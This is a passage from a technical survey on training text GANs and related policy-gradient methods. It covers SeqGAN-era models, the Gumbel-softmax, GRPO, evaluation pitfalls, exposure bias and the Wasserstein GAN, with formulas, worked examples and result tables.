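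*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the generator's task to filling in blanks in a real sentence. The discriminator scored every filled-in word, so credit assignment no longer needed completions. The discriminator's input had to show which words were original. Given only "the director director guided the series", it couldn't determine which "director" was fake, since "the associate director guided" and "the director expertly guided" are both good English. The baseline came from a critic, an extra output of the discriminator network that predicted future reward. Fedus and colleagues found that the critic cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of about ten.

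### Softening the words instead

The alternative to REINFORCE is to make the words continuous during training so that the chain rule works again. Jang and colleagues did this with the Gumbel-softmax. To draw a word from probabilities π₁, …, π_k, one can add random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and take the word with the largest sum. The Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version:

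$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a blend of words, and lowering the temperature τ brings it closer to a single word. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and noise of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the blend at τ = 1 is 58% the first word, 37% the second and 5% the third. At τ = 0.1, it is 99% the first word.

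The gradient now passes from the discriminator through the blend to the generator, with much less variance than REINFORCE. But it is the gradient for blends, which no real sentence contains, so it is a biased estimate of the gradient for real words. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that lowering the temperature reduces this bias but raises the variance. A "straight-through" version gives the discriminator a real word and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for this version.

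The Gumbel-softmax did well in Jang and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, but Fedus and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such approximations had not yet given strong results with text GANs.

### ScratchGAN: training without maximum likelihood

Text GANs relied so heavily on maximum likelihood that it was hard to tell what the discriminator contributed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues removed the maximum likelihood stage and trained a generator, ScratchGAN, on the discriminator's score alone.

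A randomly initialized generator writes incoherent sentences. A discriminator that scores only whole sentences rejects them all, so the generator learns nothing. ScratchGAN's discriminator was instead a recurrent network that scored the sentence after every word, estimating whether the text so far was real. Even an incoherent sentence can begin with a plausible word or two, so some words get higher scores than others from the start of training. This also takes much less compute than SeqGAN's completions, because one pass over the sentence gives all the scores.

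The reward for the word at position t was

$$r_t = 2D(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - 1$$

which runs from −1 for certainly fake to 1 for certainly real. Keeping the reward within these bounds helped stability. The generator then maximized, at each position, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,r_s$$

The discount factor γ decides how much blame a word takes for what follows it. Suppose the discriminator scores the four prefixes of "The cat drank gravel" at 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, making the rewards 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.8:

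| | The | cat | drank | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the word | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.80 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.79 | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.80 |

The discount factors that worked best were 0.23 on news sentences and 0.79 on Wikipedia text. So on news sentences, the generator learned almost entirely from the scores of the current word and the next one or two.

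Three other choices reduced the noise. The generator trained on large batches (512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia), which averages out much of the variance of REINFORCE. A running average of past rewards served as the baseline. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also regularized the discriminator with layer normalization, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights, to keep it from memorizing the real sentences. On the small Penn Treebank dataset, the discriminator quickly overfitted.

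"Training Language GANs from Scratch" started with a version of SeqGAN that had per-word rewards and no pre-training, then added changes one after another. Together, they reduced the Fréchet embedding distance from 0.084 to 0.015. This metric adapts the Fréchet distance for images to text, using sentence vectors computed by another network. Larger batches brought the biggest improvement because they reduced the variance of the gradient and made adversarial training more stable. Regularizing the discriminator brought the second biggest. The other changes were pre-trained word vectors and a reward baseline, which helped only on some datasets. Because the changes were cumulative, the improvement measured for each depends partly on the order in which they were added.

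The recipe was stable across 50 runs that differed only in their random seed. None diverged, and the distance averaged 0.018 with little variation. Several other ideas failed or made no difference, including five discriminator updates per generator update, ensembles of discriminators, and a curriculum that switched from a simple discriminator to a more complex one.

Although described as trained "from scratch", the generator began with some knowledge of which words are similar, because its word vectors came from GloVe, a method that learns them from how words occur together in a large body of text. The final text was far better than word salad but still poor. One randomly chosen sample begins "Keith is also held in 2005 and Ted's a successful campaign spokeswoman".

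### How the same step works now

Language models still learn from scores by policy gradient. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward and supply a baseline, much like MaskGAN's critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops this network. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same question, a referee scores them r₁, …, r_G, and each answer's advantage is its standardized score:

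$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The policy π then maximizes the following expression, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$\min\big(w\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and π_ref is the reference model for the KL penalty. On the first update w is 1, and the gradient is that of REINFORCE with the advantage as the reward, apart from the KL penalty and the division by length. On later updates, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much more than a fraction ε from its starting value.

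If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it lacks the word-by-word credit that text GAN researchers worked hard to get. Comparing answers within the group recovers some of it. Suppose a group has two answers, "The cat drank gravel", scored 0.1, and "The cat drank milk", scored 0.9. Their advantages are −1 and 1. The first three words are the same in both, so their updates cancel, leaving only a push away from "gravel" and towards "milk".

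Subtracting the group's mean predates GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, up to a constant factor, it is equivalent to REINFORCE with the average score of the other answers as the baseline. MaliGAN also used weights relative to a group. GRPO added division by the standard deviation, which *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets as an adaptive step size.

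When the referee is a learned model, dividing by the standard deviation of its scores can give noise as much effect on training as real differences in quality. If the referee scores four answers 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the best and worst get advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

When all the scores in a group are identical, the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick calculated that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, this would happen to 44% of groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. GRPO remains a standard baseline for new methods, for instance in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026).

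When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same low score, which is the problem SeqGAN had with too little pre-training. Pre-trained language models mostly avoid this because they start out competent. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* solved 46.8% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset before reinforcement learning and 51.7% afterwards. If a model gets a question right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will be all right or all wrong. If it gets the question right 5% of the time, about two-thirds of such groups will be all wrong. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, which reduces that share to about 4%.

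The maximum likelihood stage, which ScratchGAN skipped, has become by far the larger part of a language model's training. The policy gradient now starts from a model that can already write fluent text and solve many of its training problems, so a referee's score only has to make its better answers more likely.

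## Why text GANs did worse than maximum likelihood

Researchers turned to text GANs largely to fix exposure bias, since a GAN's generator is trained on its own sentences. From 2016 onward, a series of papers reported GANs that wrote better text than models trained by maximum likelihood. In 2018, three groups compared the two methods more carefully, and none found a GAN that was convincingly better.

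### Tests that measured only quality

The early tests didn't penalize repetition. In SeqGAN's test on artificial sentences, a generator's score depended only on how probable its output was under the oracle, the network that had generated those sentences. A generator that repeated one very probable sentence would have scored extremely well.

The tests on real text had the same flaw. They used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the generated text shares with reference text, so one good sentence repeated a thousand times gets a perfect score. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that SeqGAN and its early successors, with one exception, reported quality but not diversity.

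This matters because any language model can give up diversity for quality without further training. The model computes a raw score oᵢ for every word i and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature α first makes the distribution sharper or flatter:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j/\alpha)}$$

At a temperature (α) of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three words, lowering α to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Caccia and colleagues showed the effect on a model of news text. At α = 2 the grammar broke down, at 1 the sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they were good and still varied. At 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

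### The temperature sweep

Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is the better choice however much diversity the user wants. Single points can't show this, because a GAN that seems to write better may only be behaving like the other model at a lower temperature.

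The GAN in this comparison was a version of SeqGAN with optional improvements from later papers, including per-word scores, a learned baseline and access to the discriminator's features. The group ran 300 trials on each dataset to find the GAN's best settings. They ran only 50 per dataset for the maximum likelihood model, which used the same code with adversarial training switched off.

These are the scores on the artificial sentences, with the GAN results taken from the original papers:

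| Model | Negative log-likelihood under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Maximum likelihood comes last at a temperature of 1 but beats every GAN at 0.4. The best score in the table belongs to a model that writes only one sentence, so the table mainly shows that the test is flawed. For the temperature sweep, Caccia and colleagues added a measure of diversity, the probability that each generator assigns to held-out sentences from the oracle. With this measure included, maximum likelihood beat the GANs at every level of diversity.

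The news results use BLEU-5, which counts sequences of up to five words, and Self-BLEU-5, which compares a model's sentences with one another. A high Self-BLEU means the model repeats itself.

| | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
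| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The model trained with maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN on both measures. At this temperature, its text is more repetitive than that of the other three GANs, but the rest of its curve beats them too.

BLEU is a poor measure of quality, though. Maximum likelihood scores higher than real text here, and Caccia and colleagues found that a model tuned to match real text's BLEU wrote incoherent sentences. The sentences were consistently good only when they lowered the temperature until BLEU-5 was about twice that of real text. They therefore repeated the sweep with two measures based on language models. The language-model score is the probability of the generated text under a model trained on real text. The reverse score is the probability of real text under a model trained on the generated text, which is low if the generator leaves things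 out. Maximum likelihood again did better than the GANs.

### Other tests and their biases

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) reached a slightly more cautious conclusion in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*. They ran 100 trials for each model on 600,000 short sentences, then retrained the best version seven times to measure the effect of the random seed. People rated grammar and clarity from 1 to 5 and gave real sentences 4.27.

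| Model | BLEU-4 ↑ | Fréchet distance ↓ | Language-model score ↓ | Reverse score ↓ | Human rating ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.204 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one score per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, one score per word | 0.192 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN, scored completions | 0.213 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| GAN with softened words | 0.197 | 1.464 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

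The last row shows how little BLEU can detect. The GAN with softened words produced text such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into". Its BLEU score was almost the same as maximum likelihood's, but people rated its text two points lower.

The simplest SeqGAN came closest to beating maximum likelihood. Its sentences were slightly more probable and people rated them slightly higher, although the difference in ratings was within the variation between runs. Its reverse score was clearly worse. Semeniuta and colleagues interpreted this as better precision and much worse recall, meaning that the generator wrote fewer bad sentences but covered less of the data. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't detect this loss of coverage.

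In the hyperparameter search, the GANs scored best on Fréchet distance when the generator's learning rate after pre-training was as low as the search allowed, which was close to no adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues likewise found that their best GANs had the smallest learning rate and a lot of pre-training.

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib et al., 2018) measured how well a GAN predicts real text by recording the probability SeqGAN assigned to each next character in passages from Wikipedia. SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits per character after maximum likelihood pre-training and 1.99 after adversarial training. The best language model at the time needed 1.19. The increase of 0.14 bits per character during adversarial training makes a typical passage of 100 characters about 16,000 times less probable.

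In this test the model always continues real text, so the test can't detect the benefit that GANs promised. Tevet and colleagues acknowledged that it neutralizes exposure bias. It also measures exactly what maximum likelihood optimizes. The same caution applies to the results for ScratchGAN, the text GAN with no maximum likelihood stage. Its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood. A perplexity of 42 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues noted that perplexity favors maximum likelihood because it is mode-covering. They also suspected that language-model scores favor models trained the same way as the scoring model.

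ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the overall meaning of generated and real sentences. The group interpreted this as slightly better global consistency but worse local consistency. The lead is weak evidence because the group also used this distance to select its best models. Its experiment with BLEU is more convincing. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, close to the 20.73 for real text, although its sentences were very poor.

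Probability under a language model is also a flawed measure of quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared it with human judgments and found that people generally prefer more probable sentences, but that the most probable ones are surprisingly bad, which the paper calls the "likelihood trap". So none of these measures would be enough alone. The case against the early GANs is that they did worse on several measures with different biases, and that the best settings used very little adversarial training.

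### Later text GANs that beat their baselines

A few later GANs did better than maximum likelihood. All of them started from pre-trained models.

*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) changed how the generator samples text during training. Policy-gradient training normally samples at a temperature of 1, which often produces very unlikely words. ColdGANs sample at a low temperature and correct for this by multiplying each update by π(x)/π̂(x), the sentence's probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability under the colder sampling. The average gradient stays the same, but the samples tend to have higher probability under the generator. The discriminator also trains on the colder samples.

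They tested this with T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, on writing questions about a paragraph and summarizing news. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one.

| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, sampling at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| GAN, sampling at temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |

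The ordinary GAN made the model worse, and colder sampling made it slightly better. On news text, the best ColdGANs also beat maximum likelihood at every temperature tested, though only on BLEU and Self-BLEU. The gains were smaller on a larger model, BART: 0.37 BLEU-4 points for question generation and 0.22 ROUGE-L points for summarization. Human raters scored the GAN-trained BART's questions higher for fluency (4.36 out of 5, against 3.80 for maximum likelihood) but slightly lower for whether they could be answered (4.01, against 4.11).

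*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) trained GPT-2 against a discriminator built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained model that processes text in both directions. The discriminator was given a real and a generated text together and estimated which was more realistic. The generator trained with PPO, and up to 30% of its training examples were human texts with a fixed reward. When the model had to write a story's ending, people preferred the GAN's version in 60.5% of comparisons and the maximum likelihood version in 23.4%. When it had to write a sentence containing given words, the figures were 59.6% and 34.6%. When it wrote news sentences with no prompt, people preferred each version in 44.2% of comparisons.

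*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) introduced SelfGAN, which does without policy gradients:

1. The generator searches for a good output with the discriminator's help. The discriminator scores unfinished texts, and the search abandons those that look machine-written.
2. The generator learns the resulting text by ordinary maximum likelihood, as if a person had written it.
3. The discriminator trains to tell these texts from human ones, and the cycle repeats.

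Human raters scored summaries from SelfGAN higher than those from maximum likelihood for relevance (3.9 versus 3.2) and coherence (3.5 versus 3.1). Consistency with the article barely changed. Training with SelfGAN took 26 hours, compared with two for maximum likelihood.

These results show that adversarial training can improve a text generator, but they don't overturn the earlier comparisons. The clearest gains came on tasks with a specific input, where losing diversity does less harm because variety comes mainly from the inputs. TextGAIL also mixed in human text, which Wu and colleagues described as similar in theory to adding a maximum likelihood loss.

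### How much exposure bias mattered

Caccia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood also beat GANs on long news sentences, where exposure bias should do the most harm because errors have more time to build up. They concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training on discrete words.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested directly for exposure bias. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both real passages and passages it had written. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of real passages should be much better, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

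The gap was tiny, with the ratio of the two BLEU scores staying between 0.998 and 1.003 for passages of 20 to 60 words. A related measure of diversity rose slightly, from 1.002 to 1.008. But when the researchers scrambled the words of the real passages, the ratio was 1.06 for short passages and 1.10 for long ones. Even after a scrambled passage, the model soon returned to fairly good sentences, which He and colleagues called self-recovery. These measures mostly count word sequences, so they could miss a continuation that reads well but makes no sense.

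Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated text generation as imitation learning and found that errors do accumulate, that perplexity doesn't capture this, and that the accumulation makes the text worse.

An experiment in *ColdGANs* suggests that both sides are partly right. Scialom and colleagues trained one discriminator on text that a model had written normally, and another on words that the model had predicted after real text. The first discriminator's advantage over the second grew as the text got longer, as exposure bias would cause it to. But the second was also fairly accurate, even though the model had never had to continue its own writing. Exposure bias was only one of the differences between generated and human text, so removing it couldn't have made the two indistinguishable. The early GANs removed it, but in exchange they had to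 learn from a much noisier training signal.

### Noisy gradients and sparse rewards

There is good evidence that noise held text GANs back. ScratchGAN improved most from larger batches, and sampling at a lower temperature took a GAN from worse than maximum likelihood to better. Scialom and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 has a more than 99.96% chance of picking at least one word from the unlikely tail within 20 words. Most of the sentences an ordinary text GAN learns from therefore contain an odd word.

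SelfGAN supports the same explanation, because it kept the discriminator, removed the policy gradient and still improved the generator. Its discriminator's gradients also had half the variance of a ColdGAN's. When the researchers removed the discriminator and let the generator imitate its own ordinary output, training diverged, so imitation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Wu and colleagues found that pre-training alone doesn't solve the problem. When they used pre-trained models in SeqGAN, training diverged, with a perplexity of 140. TextGAIL reached 14.85 on the same task, but its perplexity was 111 without PPO and 133 without the human examples. PPO and the human examples both keep the generator close to its starting point, so these results show that large updates are dangerous. They don't show how much of the danger comes from noise and how much from a changing discriminator.

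The evidence that sparse rewards were a major cause is weaker. Much of the work on text GANs tried to score each word separately. Yet in Semeniuta and colleagues' comparison, the version with one score per sentence had a better Fréchet distance and better human ratings than the versions with per-word scores or completions. ColdGANs used an even cruder reward of 1 if the discriminator classified the text as human and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are a serious obstacle for a randomly initialized generator, but they seem to matter less than the choice of samples when the generator already writes well.

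### Lost entropy

Caccia and colleagues saw the generator's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs, fall sharply as soon as adversarial training started. This helps explain the early successes, since a GAN with lower entropy produces less varied but cleaner sentences, which scored well on the tests.

Lower entropy doesn't fully explain why the GANs did worse. If adversarial training had only lowered entropy, and had done so as efficiently as a lower temperature does, the GANs' curves would have matched those of maximum likelihood. Their curves were worse, so the GANs must have either lost more diversity than necessary for the quality they gained or learned something wrong. Caccia and colleagues left open which of these happened.

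### Discriminators that misjudge likely text

Weak discriminators are another proposed cause, but "weak" needs some care. Discriminators can be very good at spotting machine-written text, with accuracy of around 97% on long articles. Scialom and colleagues found that this accuracy doesn't carry over to samples drawn at another temperature. They trained discriminators on summaries that one generator had written at different temperatures, then recorded the average probability each gave that a text was human:

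| Discriminator's training samples | Human text | Most likely output (temperature 0) | Ordinary samples (temperature 1) | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Both of these and random words | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

An ordinary text GAN uses the kind of discriminator in the second row. It easily rejects the generator's ordinary samples but gives the generator's most likely outputs almost the same score as human text. A summarization system outputs these most likely texts, and a generator produces them more often as its entropy falls. The discriminator in the first row makes the opposite mistake and even accepts random words. Training a discriminator on every kind of sample fixes both problems but makes it less confident about human text.

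This may be as important as noisy gradients. We can't separate the two causes from the success of ColdGANs, because colder sampling both reduced the noise and trained the discriminator on the texts that mattered.

Pre-training the discriminator also helps. When Wu and colleagues started TextGAIL's discriminator from random parameters, perplexity rose from 14.85 to 16.94 and BLEU-2 fell from 16.2 to 15.1. They also had the discriminator choose the sensible ending for short stories, a task it wasn't trained on. It chose correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% without pre-training. GPT-2, fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on similar stories, was correct 69.6% of the time when it picked the ending to which it assigned a higher probability. So the discriminator had learned something about sensible endings that a generator of about the same size had not.

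### Using the discriminator to re-rank text

One way to use that knowledge is to leave the generator alone and let the discriminator choose among its outputs. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*. They kept a language model fixed and trained a discriminator to tell its continuations from human ones. The two together define a new distribution:

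$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x)\, e^{-E(x)}$$

The energy E(x) is the discriminator's log-odds that x is generated. With a perfect discriminator, P is exactly the data distribution, for the same reason as in Beltran-Velez and colleagues' work on images. To write a text, the system draws 10,000 continuations from the language model and samples one with probability proportional to e^{−E}, so it doesn't need a policy gradient to use the discriminator's score.

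On news text, doing this with a discriminator that read in both directions lowered perplexity from 17.6 to 14.6. A single language model with more parameters than the two networks combined reached only 15.7. People preferred the re-ranked text to the original model's in about 56% of cases, and in 59% when the discriminator was larger and pre-trained. They showed no clear preference for the bigger language model's text over the small one's, even though the bigger model had lower perplexity.

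So a discriminator can contain information about human text that the generator lacks, and that information can improve the output. It is therefore unlikely that text GANs failed only because their discriminators had no useful information to add. But some of that information may be hard for a generator to learn. A discriminator that processed text only from left to right, as the generator does, lowered perplexity to about 15.6, roughly matching the bigger language model, and people didn't clearly prefer the resulting text. The discriminators that made a visible difference could process the finished text in both directions, which a generator can't do while it is still writing.

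SelfGAN shows that training can give a generator at least part of the benefit of discriminator-guided search. A separate discriminator classified 20.6% of the maximum likelihood model's questions as human when the search was guided, compared with 15.0% when it was not. After SelfGAN training, the generator reached 21.9% without guidance.

Re-ranking, like any system that picks the best of several answers, can only choose from texts that the language model already produces. Deng and colleagues warned that their discriminator mostly reduces the weight of the worst samples, and that the method would be hopelessly inefficient with a poor language model.

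### Which causes remain in pre-trained models

Pre-training has removed the worst of the sparse-reward problem. Together with clipped updates and group baselines, it has also made policy gradients usable at scale. Adversarial training now sometimes adds to what maximum likelihood achieves, as it did for Chi and colleagues in 2025 and Wiliński and colleagues in 2026.

Referees can still score unfamiliar text wrongly. A frozen reward model has a similar problem to the discriminator trained only at temperature 1, because training moves the generator toward outputs the referee wasn't trained to score. The generator also still loses entropy, since any method that raises the probability of high-scoring samples tends to concentrate the generator on them.

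Exposure bias has become a more practical concern, particularly when a small model learns from a larger one's worked solutions. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured it in models that handle both images and text. It added up the student's divergence from its teacher over each answer, first with the reference text as the preceding words and then with the student's own. The gap between the two totals widened as the answers got longer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst-case analysis for reasoning, in which the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, intuitively because the chance of having already gone wrong rises with each step and every later step may suffer. The analysis doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

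These findings are compatible with the tiny effect that He and colleagues measured. A model writing an encyclopedia article can recover from a strange sentence because many continuations are acceptable, whereas one wrong intermediate result in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, however fluent the rest is.

The usual remedy is now on-policy distillation, which doesn't need a discriminator. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. If the student writes "The cat drank gravel", the teacher's probabilities can show that "milk" was much more likely after "The cat drank". *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) notes that ordinary distillation gives equally detailed feedback but on the teacher's text, while training on a reward uses the student's text but lacks feedback on each token. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM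 Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy methods work well in practice, although the theory behind them has lagged.

On-policy distillation thus trains a model on its own writing, as text GANs were meant to, but without their sparse and noisy signal. It requires a teacher worth imitating at every token. A model that trains on its own judgments has no such teacher and usually learns from a single score for each answer, as SeqGAN's generator did.

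## When the discriminator is too accurate to teach

A referee's score helps a generator only if better outputs score higher than worse ones. A very accurate discriminator may instead give everything the generator produces a score close to zero. Researchers working on image GANs therefore had to limit how much they trained the discriminator. Language-model training has a version of the same problem, and also the opposite one, in which the referee can no longer tell answers apart.

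### Why a perfect discriminator gives no gradient

In theory the discriminator should stay close to its optimum, but in practice the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

An image generator might turn 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values. Its possible outputs form a thin surface inside the space of all images, much as a sheet of paper takes up almost none of the volume of a room. Real images also seem to lie on or near a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable area, so a discriminator can be right about almost every image. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator exists in this situation. It outputs 1 on and around the real images and 0 on and around the generated ones. A small change to a generated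 image therefore doesn't change its score, so the gradient is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2 however close the two surfaces are.

A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its scores and gradients are within ε of perfect, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. As ε shrinks, so does the gradient.

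A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Real examples follow a bell curve centered at 0, and generated examples follow a bell curve of the same width centered at 1. The generator needs to move its examples one unit to the left. If s is the standard deviation of both curves, the best discriminator gives an example at 1 the score

$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{1/(2s^2)}}$$

The last three columns give the strength of the leftward push on that example under three different losses:

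| Standard deviation s | Score D* | Original loss | Non-saturating loss | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.00009 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | 1 |

The generator has the same distance to cover in every row, and only the overlap between the curves changes. Once the curves are several standard deviations apart, the original loss gives the generator almost no gradient.

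Arjovsky and Bottou also measured this on real networks. They trained DCGAN, a standard image GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were very good. After 4,000 steps, the gradient reaching the generator under the original loss had fallen by up to five orders of magnitude. Training the discriminator only briefly avoids this but makes the generator's updates inaccurate.

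### The non-saturating loss

The usual fix for image GANs was the non-saturating loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in the first GAN paper. With this loss, the generator maximizes log D instead of minimizing log(1 − D). When the discriminator confidently rejects an example, D is close to zero. The original loss multiplies the slope of the discriminator's log-odds by D, while the non-saturating loss multiplies it by 1 − D, which is close to one.

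In the table, the push no longer vanishes, but it grows from 0.62 to 100 as the overlap shrinks, even though the distance to cover is still one unit. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with this loss, the generator's gradients also became larger, as well as noisier, as the new discriminator trained, and following them made the images noticeably worse.

They proved two results that help explain this. Against the optimal discriminator, a step on the non-saturating loss follows the gradient of

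$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

The second term has a minus sign, so that part of the update pushes the generator away from the data. They also showed that the updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors are random noise, independent of the errors in its gradient. They admitted that this independence assumption is too strong, so the measured gradients are better evidence than the theorem.

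Another remedy is to add random noise to both the real and the generated examples given to the discriminator. In the one-dimensional example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the narrowest curves makes them almost as wide as the curves in the first row, and the original loss works again. The researcher can reduce the noise as the generator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou warned that the generator's update must also use noisy examples. Otherwise the generator trains on noise-free outputs that the discriminator was not trained to score, and it can learn to produce meaningless images that score well.

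### Wasserstein distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures only how much two distributions overlap. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the difference with real examples on one vertical line and generated examples on a parallel line at a distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the generated examples move closer to the real ones.

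Computing the distance directly is impractical, but it has an equivalent form that a network can learn:

$$W(p,q) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

The network f is called a critic because it gives a score instead of a probability. It is trained to score real examples as far above generated ones as possible. The Lipschitz constraint, written under the maximum, means that the scores of two examples can't differ by more than the distance between the examples. In the one-dimensional example, the best critic is f(x) = −x. Its average is 0 on real examples and −1 on generated ones, which gives a distance of 1, and its slope is the same everywhere.

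The constraint keeps the critic's gradient from vanishing as the critic trains, and more training makes the gradient more reliable. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommended training the critic to optimality, and in practice they gave it five steps for every generator step. They enforced the constraint by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it.

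Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed what goes wrong with clipping. Clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and in a 12-layer critic the gradients either exploded or vanished at each of the three clipping limits they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, so that the critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] + 10\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big]$$

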